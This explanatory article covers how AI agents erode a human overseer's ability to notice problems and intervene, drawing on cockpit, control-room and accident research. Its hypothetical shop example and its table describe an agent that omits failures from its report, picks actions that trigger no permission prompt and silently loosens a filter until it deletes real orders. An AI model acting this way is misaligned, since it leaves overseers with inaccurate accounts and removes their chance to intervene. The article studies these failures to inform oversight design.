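# AI agents that erode a human's ability to notice problems and intervene

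## What people need in order to supervise an agent, and how they lose it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent keeps reading files, running programs and sending messages, and the result of each step feeds into the next. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) define agents partly as systems that run with only limited or intermittent human oversight.

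Companies and lawmakers count on a person, the overseer, to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. With AI agents, the overseer is usually the user, who also wants the job finished. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that almost the whole burden of oversight now falls on the user. An agent can leave the user formally in charge and still take away the means to notice a problem or the time to stop it. Psychologists and engineers encountered similar problems in cockpits and chemical plants decades ago, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

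### One task from the user's side

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to delete the test orders from the shop's database. The shop has two databases, a live one and a copy for trying things out, and a settings file determines which one programs use.

The agent first reads three files. The owner sees a single line with the number of files read and can press a key to see their names. One of them is the settings file, which points to the live database. Next, the agent writes a short script and tries to run it. The owner may then get a permission prompt, which asks them to approve one action before the agent takes it. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network trigger such a prompt. The prompt shows the command, which includes the script's name but not the database's, because the script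 gets the database from the settings file. So the owner learns only that something is about to delete orders, and approves it, which is reasonable because they asked the agent to delete orders.

The script fails on a date format. The agent loosens the filter and asks again to run a command that looks the same as before, and this time it runs. In its final message, the agent reports that it deleted 412 test orders. The looser filter also caught some real orders, but the only record of this is in a log the owner has no reason to open.

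In Claude Code's auto mode, the owner would have seen even less. A second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous, and Anthropic has made this the default for ordinary interactive sessions. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for both arrangements. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the human in the loop may set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity or inspect the finished work, and sees different information in each role.

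### Situation awareness and two ways of losing it

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators would say that the shop owner lacked situation awareness. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The owner perceived the deletion. Understanding it would have meant knowing that the script pointed at the live database, and anticipating would have meant foreseeing, for example, that the night's backup would overwrite the previous day's good copy. Each level depends on the one below it, but a screen that shows every command in full can help a person perceive what is happening without helping them understand it or anticipate what comes next.

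Mode confusion means believing that a system is in one operating state when it is in another, and so being surprised by what it does. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, attributes it to a user losing track of the current setting combined with a device that treats the same input differently depending on that setting. Both can happen in Claude Code. Pressing Shift+Tab steps through its modes, and the status bar shows which one is active. In plan mode, where the agent may research but normally may not edit, Shift+Tab leaves the mode, unless a finished plan is on the screen awaiting a decision, in which case it approves the plan. Anthropic's documentation warns users about this. The design makes mode errors possible, but this doesn't show that they are common.

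In an aircraft, such an error can be disastrous. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reconstructed how a mode change contributed to a crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier, which also switched the automation into a mode that idles the engines and ignores any altitude limits in the programme. The crew discovered this only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that surprises are most likely when a system acts without being instructed immediately beforehand, its user has gaps in understanding how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. An agent that works for an hour from a one-line request meets the first condition by design.

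A person is out of the loop when they have watched automation for so long, or so passively, that they are slow to take over or fail to do so. This can happen even when they know exactly which mode the system is in.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, is the classic account of how people lose what they need to supervise a machine. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who think operators are unreliable will try to replace them with automation. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

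Taking over requires skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves. Both fade without practice, and people acquire the knowledge mainly by running the plant. Operators also need a working picture of what the process is doing right now. Those who controlled plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. An operator responding to an alarm hasn't had time to do this, and must act on minimal information when something has probably gone wrong and the job therefore demands more skill than usual.

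Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators instead, but someone still has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person could and takes more factors into account, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules, a task Bainbridge called impossible. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

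Bainbridge was arguing from other people's studies, and some parts of the argument apply to AI agents better than others. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens. A coding agent fills the screen with text, so boredom is at most part of its user's difficulty. The point about checking decisions in real time applies much better. Mitchell and colleagues describe users facing intermediate actions and outputs that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

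### The intervention window

Whether an overseer can prevent a particular harm is partly a matter of arithmetic. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of trouble a person could see and the moment the harm can no longer be undone. An intervention succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < intervention window.

Suppose the shop's owner takes 20 seconds to notice that the number of orders is falling, 40 seconds to work out that the agent is in the live database and 5 seconds to stop it, or 65 seconds in total. If the deletion takes 9 seconds and is final, the owner is 56 seconds too late. Practice would hardly help, since noticing alone takes longer than the whole deletion. If the database keeps deleted orders for 24 hours, the same owner has nearly a day to spare.

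A long recovery window helps only if someone checks before it closes. If the deletion happens at six on Friday evening and the owner next opens the order list at nine on Monday morning, the owner discovers it after 63 hours, too late to use the 24-hour recovery window.

An AI agent took nine seconds to erase the data of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A single call to the hosting service wiped both the data and the backups, which were on the same storage volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the company's complaint that the service did not ask for confirmation.

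Designers can work on either side of the inequality. A prompt before an action lets the person think while nothing is happening. But if the agent asks after an irreversible step, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes, the person has been notified and has no control. Designers can also delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge's rule was to build a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and not to build the process if that is impossible and failure would be unacceptable.

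### Three routes and three sources

Overseers can run out of time to intervene for three reasons. Hidden state, such as the database address in the shop's settings file, makes problems take longer to notice and understand. Missing or excessive alerts mostly delay noticing, because either no warning arrives or it arrives among so many harmless ones that nobody reads it. An agent's speed shortens the time in which intervention can still help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that as agents execute longer and more complex chains of actions, it becomes impossible for people to approve each action. It proposes fixed points for human decisions, chosen according to risk and reversibility.

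Each route can start with the design of the interface, human habit or the agent's own behaviour. The table gives a shop example of each combination.

| | Interface design | Human habit | The agent's own behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The screen folds file names into one line | The owner never opens the log | The final report omits the failed first attempt |
| Missing or excessive alerts | The tool asks about every trivial command | The owner approves without reading | The agent picks a method that triggers no prompt |
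| Speed | Deletions take effect with no delay | The owner runs five agents and looks in once an hour | The agent packs hundreds of deletions into one script |

Problems in different columns need different remedies. Redesigning a screen will not stop an agent from leaving failures out of its report, and retraining the model does little for an owner who never reads the report. The columns overlap in practice. For example, approval fatigue is the human habit of approving prompts without reading them after many harmless ones, but an interface that prompts too often produces it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes it to constant clicking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

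Nothing in the agent's column requires an intention to deceive. Bainbridge described the same effect in automatic controllers, which have no intentions. A controller that keeps compensating for a fault holds the readings steady, which hides the fault until it is beyond control. An agent that quietly retries a failing command until some version works hides the problem in much the same way.

Training can push in this direction too. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores reflect what human raters prefer. If raters like short, confident reports, the model will tend to produce them, even when they leave out something important. Mitchell and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which careless approvals from tired overseers count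 as evidence of success in the next round of training.

Not every omission counts as erosion, however. In February 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's display to show a line such as "Read 3 files" instead of the files' names. *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* reports that developers objected because they used the names to catch mistakes early, check security and interrupt before the agent wasted effort. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defended the change as a way to direct attention to what matters, the edits and the output of commands. He also pointed out that users could bring the file paths back with a setting.

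Bainbridge's paper supports both views. Too many flashing red lights confuse an operator, so leaving things out can help. But an interface that is ideal for normal conditions may hide the start of abnormal ones. In the shop, two of the three file names would have been clutter on any day. The name of the settings file would have been clutter on most days too, but it mattered once the agent was about to delete something.

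## Simulator experiments with pilots and plant operators

One crash like Bangalore can't show how many other crews would have lost track of their automation in the same way. To investigate this, Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The 60-minute scenario included tasks and faults chosen to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Fourteen of the pilots already flew this aircraft for their airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as second pilot and air traffic controller, while an observer sat behind them and noted what each pilot did and said.

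The aircraft's flight management system can fly a programmed route and hold target speeds and altitudes without further input. It also switches modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine jobs, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots struggled mainly when something unusual happened, but more than 14 also had difficulty with ordinary matters, such as predicting which mode indications would appear during a normal takeoff.

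### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

Shortly before takeoff, the pilots had to explain how they would abort it at 40 knots. At that speed they would need to disconnect the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers for the pilot. During takeoff it pushes the levers forward until the engines reach takeoff thrust, and it keeps moving them toward that setting up to 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots and lets go without disconnecting it, the levers move forward again and add thrust when the aircraft should be stopping. At 64 knots the autothrottle changes mode and stops moving the levers, so the pilot can move them freely.

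Sixteen of the 20 pilots would have pulled the levers back, reversed the thrust and braked, but left out disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked them directly whether they would disconnect it, three realised what they had missed, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Of the four who gave the right answer at once, one believed that disconnecting the autothrottle was standard procedure but did not know its purpose.

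Some of those who failed knew the sequence of modes but couldn't apply it to an aborted takeoff, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. However, the pilots were only describing what they would do. In a real takeoff, they would have felt the levers move and might have reacted in time. The 16 wrong answers are therefore better evidence of how badly pilots predicted the machine's behavior than of how many would have run off the end of the runway.

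### A signal that disappeared

During the final descent, at about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut the glideslope, the radio signal that marks the correct path down to the runway. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The glideslope pointer and the steering bars vanished from the main display, and the only flag warning of a bad signal was on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. An airliner on a normal approach loses roughly 700 feet a minute, so a pilot who needs several minutes to notice has used up most of the time available to intervene. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing something from a screen may be a poor way to signal a fault.

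Even pilots who noticed a problem might not have known how to intervene. The researchers asked the pilots how they would get out of the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered a new heading and altitude to avoid other traffic. Three pilots could name all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off.

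Sarter and Woods trace these failures to pilots' wrong or incomplete ideas of how the automation behaves (faulty mental models) and to weak feedback from the cockpit's indications. Both are among the conditions they later linked to automation surprises. Each makes the other worse, because a pilot who gets little feedback has few chances to discover a misunderstanding, and a pilot who misunderstands the system doesn't know which indications to look for.

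Experience helped with some errors and hardly at all with others. Five of the six trainees at some point entered a new target and forgot to switch on the mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. That mistake shows up on ordinary flights, so pilots can learn from it, which may explain the difference. Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the groups on the aborted takeoff, the lost glideslope or the approach mode. One participant said afterwards that they had been unaware of a gap in their own knowledge.

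The study had no comparison group flying without automation, so it cannot show that the pilots would have done better by hand. Its 20 volunteers also faced more problems in an hour than they would in many months of normal flying. Still, the pilots who made the errors were working professionals using equipment already in service on passenger flights. A survey would have found fewer of these errors, since pilots cannot report gaps they are unaware of.

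### What steady automation does to attention

The pilots in that study flew the aircraft throughout and knew someone was watching them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what happens when people leave a task to a machine while they work on something else. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

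For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than those with the variable one. Some of the constant routines caught only a low share, so the quality of the automation cannot fully explain the difference, and its constancy seems to have mattered too.

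When watching the systems was the participants' only task, they detected the misses very well, whatever the routine's reliability. This suggests that when they had all three tasks, they moved their attention to the steering and the fuel, which visibly needed it all the time. The result fits less well with the idea that people simply cannot watch a machine for half an hour. Moving attention this way may be a sensible response to having three jobs at once, though it is usually called complacency, which sounds like a fault of character.

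Detecting a failure is only the first part of taking over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying stored rules. Then the expert system failed. People had lower situation awareness under automation, and this was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the operator kept.

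Endsley and Kiris considered several possible reasons, including lapses of vigilance and changes in the feedback people received. They thought the most likely reason was that people had gone from working out the answers themselves to taking in answers produced for them. If so, a person can watch the screen the whole time and still end up out of the loop.

### Pooling 18 experiments

These results raise the question of how much of a job a machine can take over before its operator's performance suffers. Researchers call this the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work of gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting the machine does. A hospital system might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump itself. The degree of automation rises with each successive step. It also rises when the machine gets more authority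 within a step, for example when it acts unless a doctor objects instead of offering a list of options.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more automation improves performance while it works but makes matters worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) they published in 2014, covering 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

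Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, from least to most automated, which makes three pairs. Tau is 1 if people perform better with the more automated system in every pair, and −1 if they perform worse in every pair. If they perform better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about .33. The team counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties, then averaged the taus across experiments.

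| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Average tau | Experiments | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | .509 | 16 | .0005 |
| Main task by hand after the automation breaks down | −.337 | 9 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | −.294 | 11 | .049 |
| Workload as people rated it | −.242 | 12 | .056 |

The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero, in the expected direction, if automation had no effect.

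Tau measures the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. An experiment could score −1 whether people took one second longer to recover or five minutes longer. The evidence for the benefits is also much stronger than for the harms. The figure for returning to manual control is based on only nine experiments. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four no effect and two a gain, and the average only just passes the conventional significance threshold of .05. Endsley and Kiris's experiment is among the clearest cases of harm, scoring −.837 on both measures.

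The most quoted finding comes from six of the experiments, which compared machines that only analyse information with machines that choose what to do. Among these six, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for returning to manual control, far more extreme than in the full set. A plausible interpretation, close to Endsley and Kiris's, is that people lose track of the situation when they no longer have to choose the action themselves. But only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual control, so the −.90 is the average of two numbers. The idea that harm begins mostly where the machine starts to select actions is worth taking seriously as a hypothesis, but it needs many more experiments before anyone could treat it as a design rule.

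### A dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most of the people in those 18 experiments were students who had practised for a few hours. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the results would hold for professionals. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they picked out the four experiments whose participants were not students and found little sign of the trade-off. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the only result for returning to manual control, which was zero, came from one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers.

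In a more direct challenge to the lumberjack account, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, put licensed crews into a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system, with the work either fully manual or automated to one of three degrees. During the test, a valve failed to close. On the lumberjack account, crews with more automation should have been less aware of the situation and worse at handling the fault. They handled it about equally well in every condition, their workload did not change as predicted, and their situation awareness rose with more automation.

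Wickens and colleagues replied that this was no proper test, and gave five reasons:

- The valve failed, while the procedure system went on working. An aid that keeps working may well help people deal with a fault elsewhere.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings were important. It did not ask what those readings currently were, as tests that freeze the simulation and question the operator do.
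- The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
- Only eight crews took part, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so nobody could compare good times with bad.

The questionnaire is the most serious of these problems, because the rise in awareness was the study's most striking result. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters and be wrong about whether it is open. The result was also statistically borderline, with a p-value of .05 in the figures that *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) presented before the study was published. Crews also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, and the p-value for that result rounds to zero. Self-reports have weaknesses, but there seems to be little reason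 for a designer to ignore licensed operators who say they feel cut off from the process.

The objection about the valve is less convincing. People who supervise automation must often deal with faults in whatever it controls, so it is useful to know that more automation did not visibly hurt performance in that situation. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and held to their sceptical conclusion.

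Other control-room results also supported Jamieson and Skraaning. In a simulator experiment at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, and the degree of automation had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance under failure. However, the participants worked alone and could ignore the procedure system, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Experts searched the data for moments when the operators had fallen out of the loop and selected 17 probable ones for closer study. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected deterioration was absent.

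Laboratory studies of novices support the trade-off reasonably well, but nobody has established it or ruled it out for trained crews. Wickens and colleagues themselves describe its application to complex real workplaces as an open question.

### From control rooms to software agents

A coding agent that decides which command to run and then runs it is well past the line between analysing and choosing. But it has no single degree of automation, because in one session it may only read files, then ask permission to edit one, then run a dozen commands unprompted. Jamieson and Skraaning had the same difficulty when they tried to grade six realistic control-room scenarios by counting what the automatic devices did and for how long. They could justify almost any grade, depending on the formula. Several airlines likewise gave up policies that ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels, because pilots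 combine its features in ways that don't fit a single ranking. Advice to keep an agent at a medium degree of automation would therefore be hard to follow, even if the evidence for it were better.

The figure for returning to manual control probably transfers least to AI agents. In those experiments the automation failed completely and the person had to take over. An aircraft keeps moving when its autopilot quits, but a shop's database usually stays as it is when an agent stops, so the owner can take an hour to work out what happened. An agent that keeps running with the wrong filter is a greater danger. The closest experimental parallels are the lost glideslope and the malfunctions that Parasuraman and colleagues' automatic routine missed, because in both cases the work still looked normal. If an agent leaves a check out of its routine, the user's only clue may be a missing line in a long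 output, which is the kind of cue the pilots were slow to see.

The direction of Parasuraman and colleagues' result should carry over to AI agents, because people hand work to agents so that they can do something else. The 20-minute figure is unlikely to carry over, since there is no reason to think attention drifts at the same rate in a flight simulation and a code editor. The result also implies that an agent's steady record can make people worse at supervising it, and that a user running five agents at once is less likely to notice problems than a user watching one.

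Faulty mental models are likely to be a bigger problem with agents than in the cockpit. Airline pilots train on one type of aircraft, whose modes are fixed and documented, and they still mispredicted its behavior. Most users of agents have no training, and the product can change from month to month. But a user facing a permission prompt has time to look something up, unlike a pilot at 40 knots.

One remedy for opaque indications is to show people more of what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested this in a series of experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. It helped operators when the automation controlled individual components of a plant. The benefit did not reappear in the third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure by itself, and they warn designers against assuming that it extends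 to automation that works like an agent.

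## Accident investigations at sea, on the road and on the stock market

Accident investigators study people who weren't expecting trouble, whereas people in a simulator know that someone is watching and that nobody will get hurt. Investigators can also often check people's memories against the machine's records. Three official US investigations show different ways that overseers lose the ability to notice problems and intervene. A cruise ship's navigation system made its state hard to see, a test car gave its operator no warning until it was too late, and a stockbroker's program traded too fast for anyone to follow.

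### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The ship was 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States, and its *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to a loose cable.

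The GPS receiver worked out the ship's position from satellite signals and passed it to the autopilot. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable began to come apart, and within another 20 minutes the receiver had lost the satellite signals for the rest of the voyage. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. These estimates did not account for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west-southwest. The coordinates on the receiver's screen kept changing, in the same size and format as before.

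The receiver did signal the change, in four ways:

- It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. It stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, so probably nobody heard it.
- It showed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" until after the grounding. The officers read coordinates off this screen every hour, and all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.
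- It marked its position data as invalid. The autopilot came from another manufacturer, whose designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, and they had not programmed the autopilot to check the mark.
- It closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

Several of the officers' other safeguards depended on the same faulty information. The autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed readings, the two results were practically identical and the alarm stayed silent. The positions that officers plotted on the paper chart also came from the GPS, so they agreed with the electronic map. Similarly, if an AI agent used the same wrong settings file to do its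 work and to check it, the check would agree with the work and give false reassurance.

On earlier voyages, brief GPS dropouts had usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm. The NTSB suggested that the officers had come to rely on this backup alarm and had stopped looking for the letters. They may also have thought that after about three years of reliable service the GPS no longer needed checking against a second source. The ship had one, a receiver for radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The board cited the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, among others, to explain the poor monitoring.

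The crew had about 33 hours to intervene after the GPS lost the satellites. The clues became easier to see as the ship approached land. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer picked up a buoy on radar where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, some 15 miles from the right one, but he could not identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun. From about 8:30 p.m. the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several red ones that ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. Because the GPS showed the ship on track, he later told the master that he had seen the next buoy, although he had not. A depth alarm could have given perhaps 40 minutes' warning, but the crew had left it at zero, the setting they used in harbour.

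Even after the lookouts' first report, the officers had nearly two hours to turn the ship, but the map in front of them showed no reason to turn.

The NTSB recommended alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them, automatic comparison of independent position sources, and a data standard that explicitly identifies dead reckoning. It also called for formal training and for officers to check positions against landmarks, depth and buoys. The advice about alarms seems the easiest to apply to AI agents, because a one-second chirp in another room is much like a warning that scrolls past in a long output while the user is doing something else.

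### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

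| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Changes this to an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Changes it back to a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Changes it to a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
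| 1.5 | 43.8 | Changes it to an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Changes it to a bicycle in the car's path, detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

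The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software predicted a collision 4.4 seconds after first detecting her, and during that time it gave the operator no sign that it was having trouble.

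The one-second delay was deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber relied on the operator to step in during that second, in which the car travelled about 60 feet, but the software did not alert her. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

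An alert at the start of the delay might not have saved the woman. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and the operator had taken control three seconds later. The operator might have reacted faster in an emergency, but she would have had only 1.2 seconds to do so, and she was looking down.

The car's factory-fitted safety system could have warned the driver sooner. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later simulated the crash 20 times, varying how the pedestrian moved. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not react, the braking prevented the collision in 17 of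 the 20 simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the margin is wide enough to suggest that switching the system off mattered.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the spot where she had put the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked her view of the woman. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A person watching the road would have had at least 5.6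 seconds to intervene, compared with 0.2 seconds for someone waiting for the car's alert.

The board also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency, which it regarded as a predictable effect of automation. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It allowed operators to drive for up to four and a half hours before a mandatory break, nine times Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a display on which little happens. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. She chose to use her phone, but Uber had created a job in which someone would eventually stop paying attention.

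After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's safety system on and put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. The company reported no increase in false alarms from removing the delay, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. It also asked the federal road-safety regulator to require and evaluate safety reports from companies testing self-driving cars. It asked Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing tests.

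### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs began sending orders that nobody had intended. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

The program, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July Knight installed new code on the servers in stages, but a technician missed one, and no second person checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused a flag that had once switched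 Power Peg on. When orders with that flag reached the missed server, Power Peg started up and kept sending orders to the market, regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. They involved 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

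Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before the losses began. At 8:01 that morning, an internal system started emailing a group of employees about an error, "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. The messages included the names of both the program and the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

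Once the market opened, senior employees quickly noticed a large position building up in one account, but they could not easily tell where the trades were coming from because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring tool did not show the limits for each account, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the program. From then on, every trade added to the harm, so there was no single point at which it became irreversible.

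The technicians had not found the cause, and they made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the program from the market. With such a rule, the technicians could have stopped the program first and looked for the cause afterwards, however long that took. Such a rule works only where stopping is safe, as it usually is for a coding agent.

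The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the losses. It fined Knight $12 million and required an independent consultant to review how the company installed software, responded to incidents and linked its financial limits to outgoing orders. Automatic limits are probably the most important of these safeguards at such speeds, because even an employee who reacted to an alert within ten seconds would have let through about 15,000 trades.

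### Hindsight and the accidents that never happened

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. On the Royal Majesty, the second officer received the lookouts' reports one at a time, while an instrument he trusted showed the ship on course. Ninety-seven emails about the same error look like an obvious warning once someone has counted them. But the SEC order does not give the number of other automated messages the same people received on an ordinary morning, so it is hard to judge how careless they were to ignore those 97.

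Hindsight also makes remedies look more certain to work than they are. The NTSB concluded that the ship would probably not have grounded if the automation had suited its operators better. That is plausible, but nobody tested it. An alarm that sounds until someone silences it would also have gone off whenever the GPS dropped out for a few minutes. The crew might have learned to silence it without checking the cause, much as people with approval fatigue approve requests without reading them.

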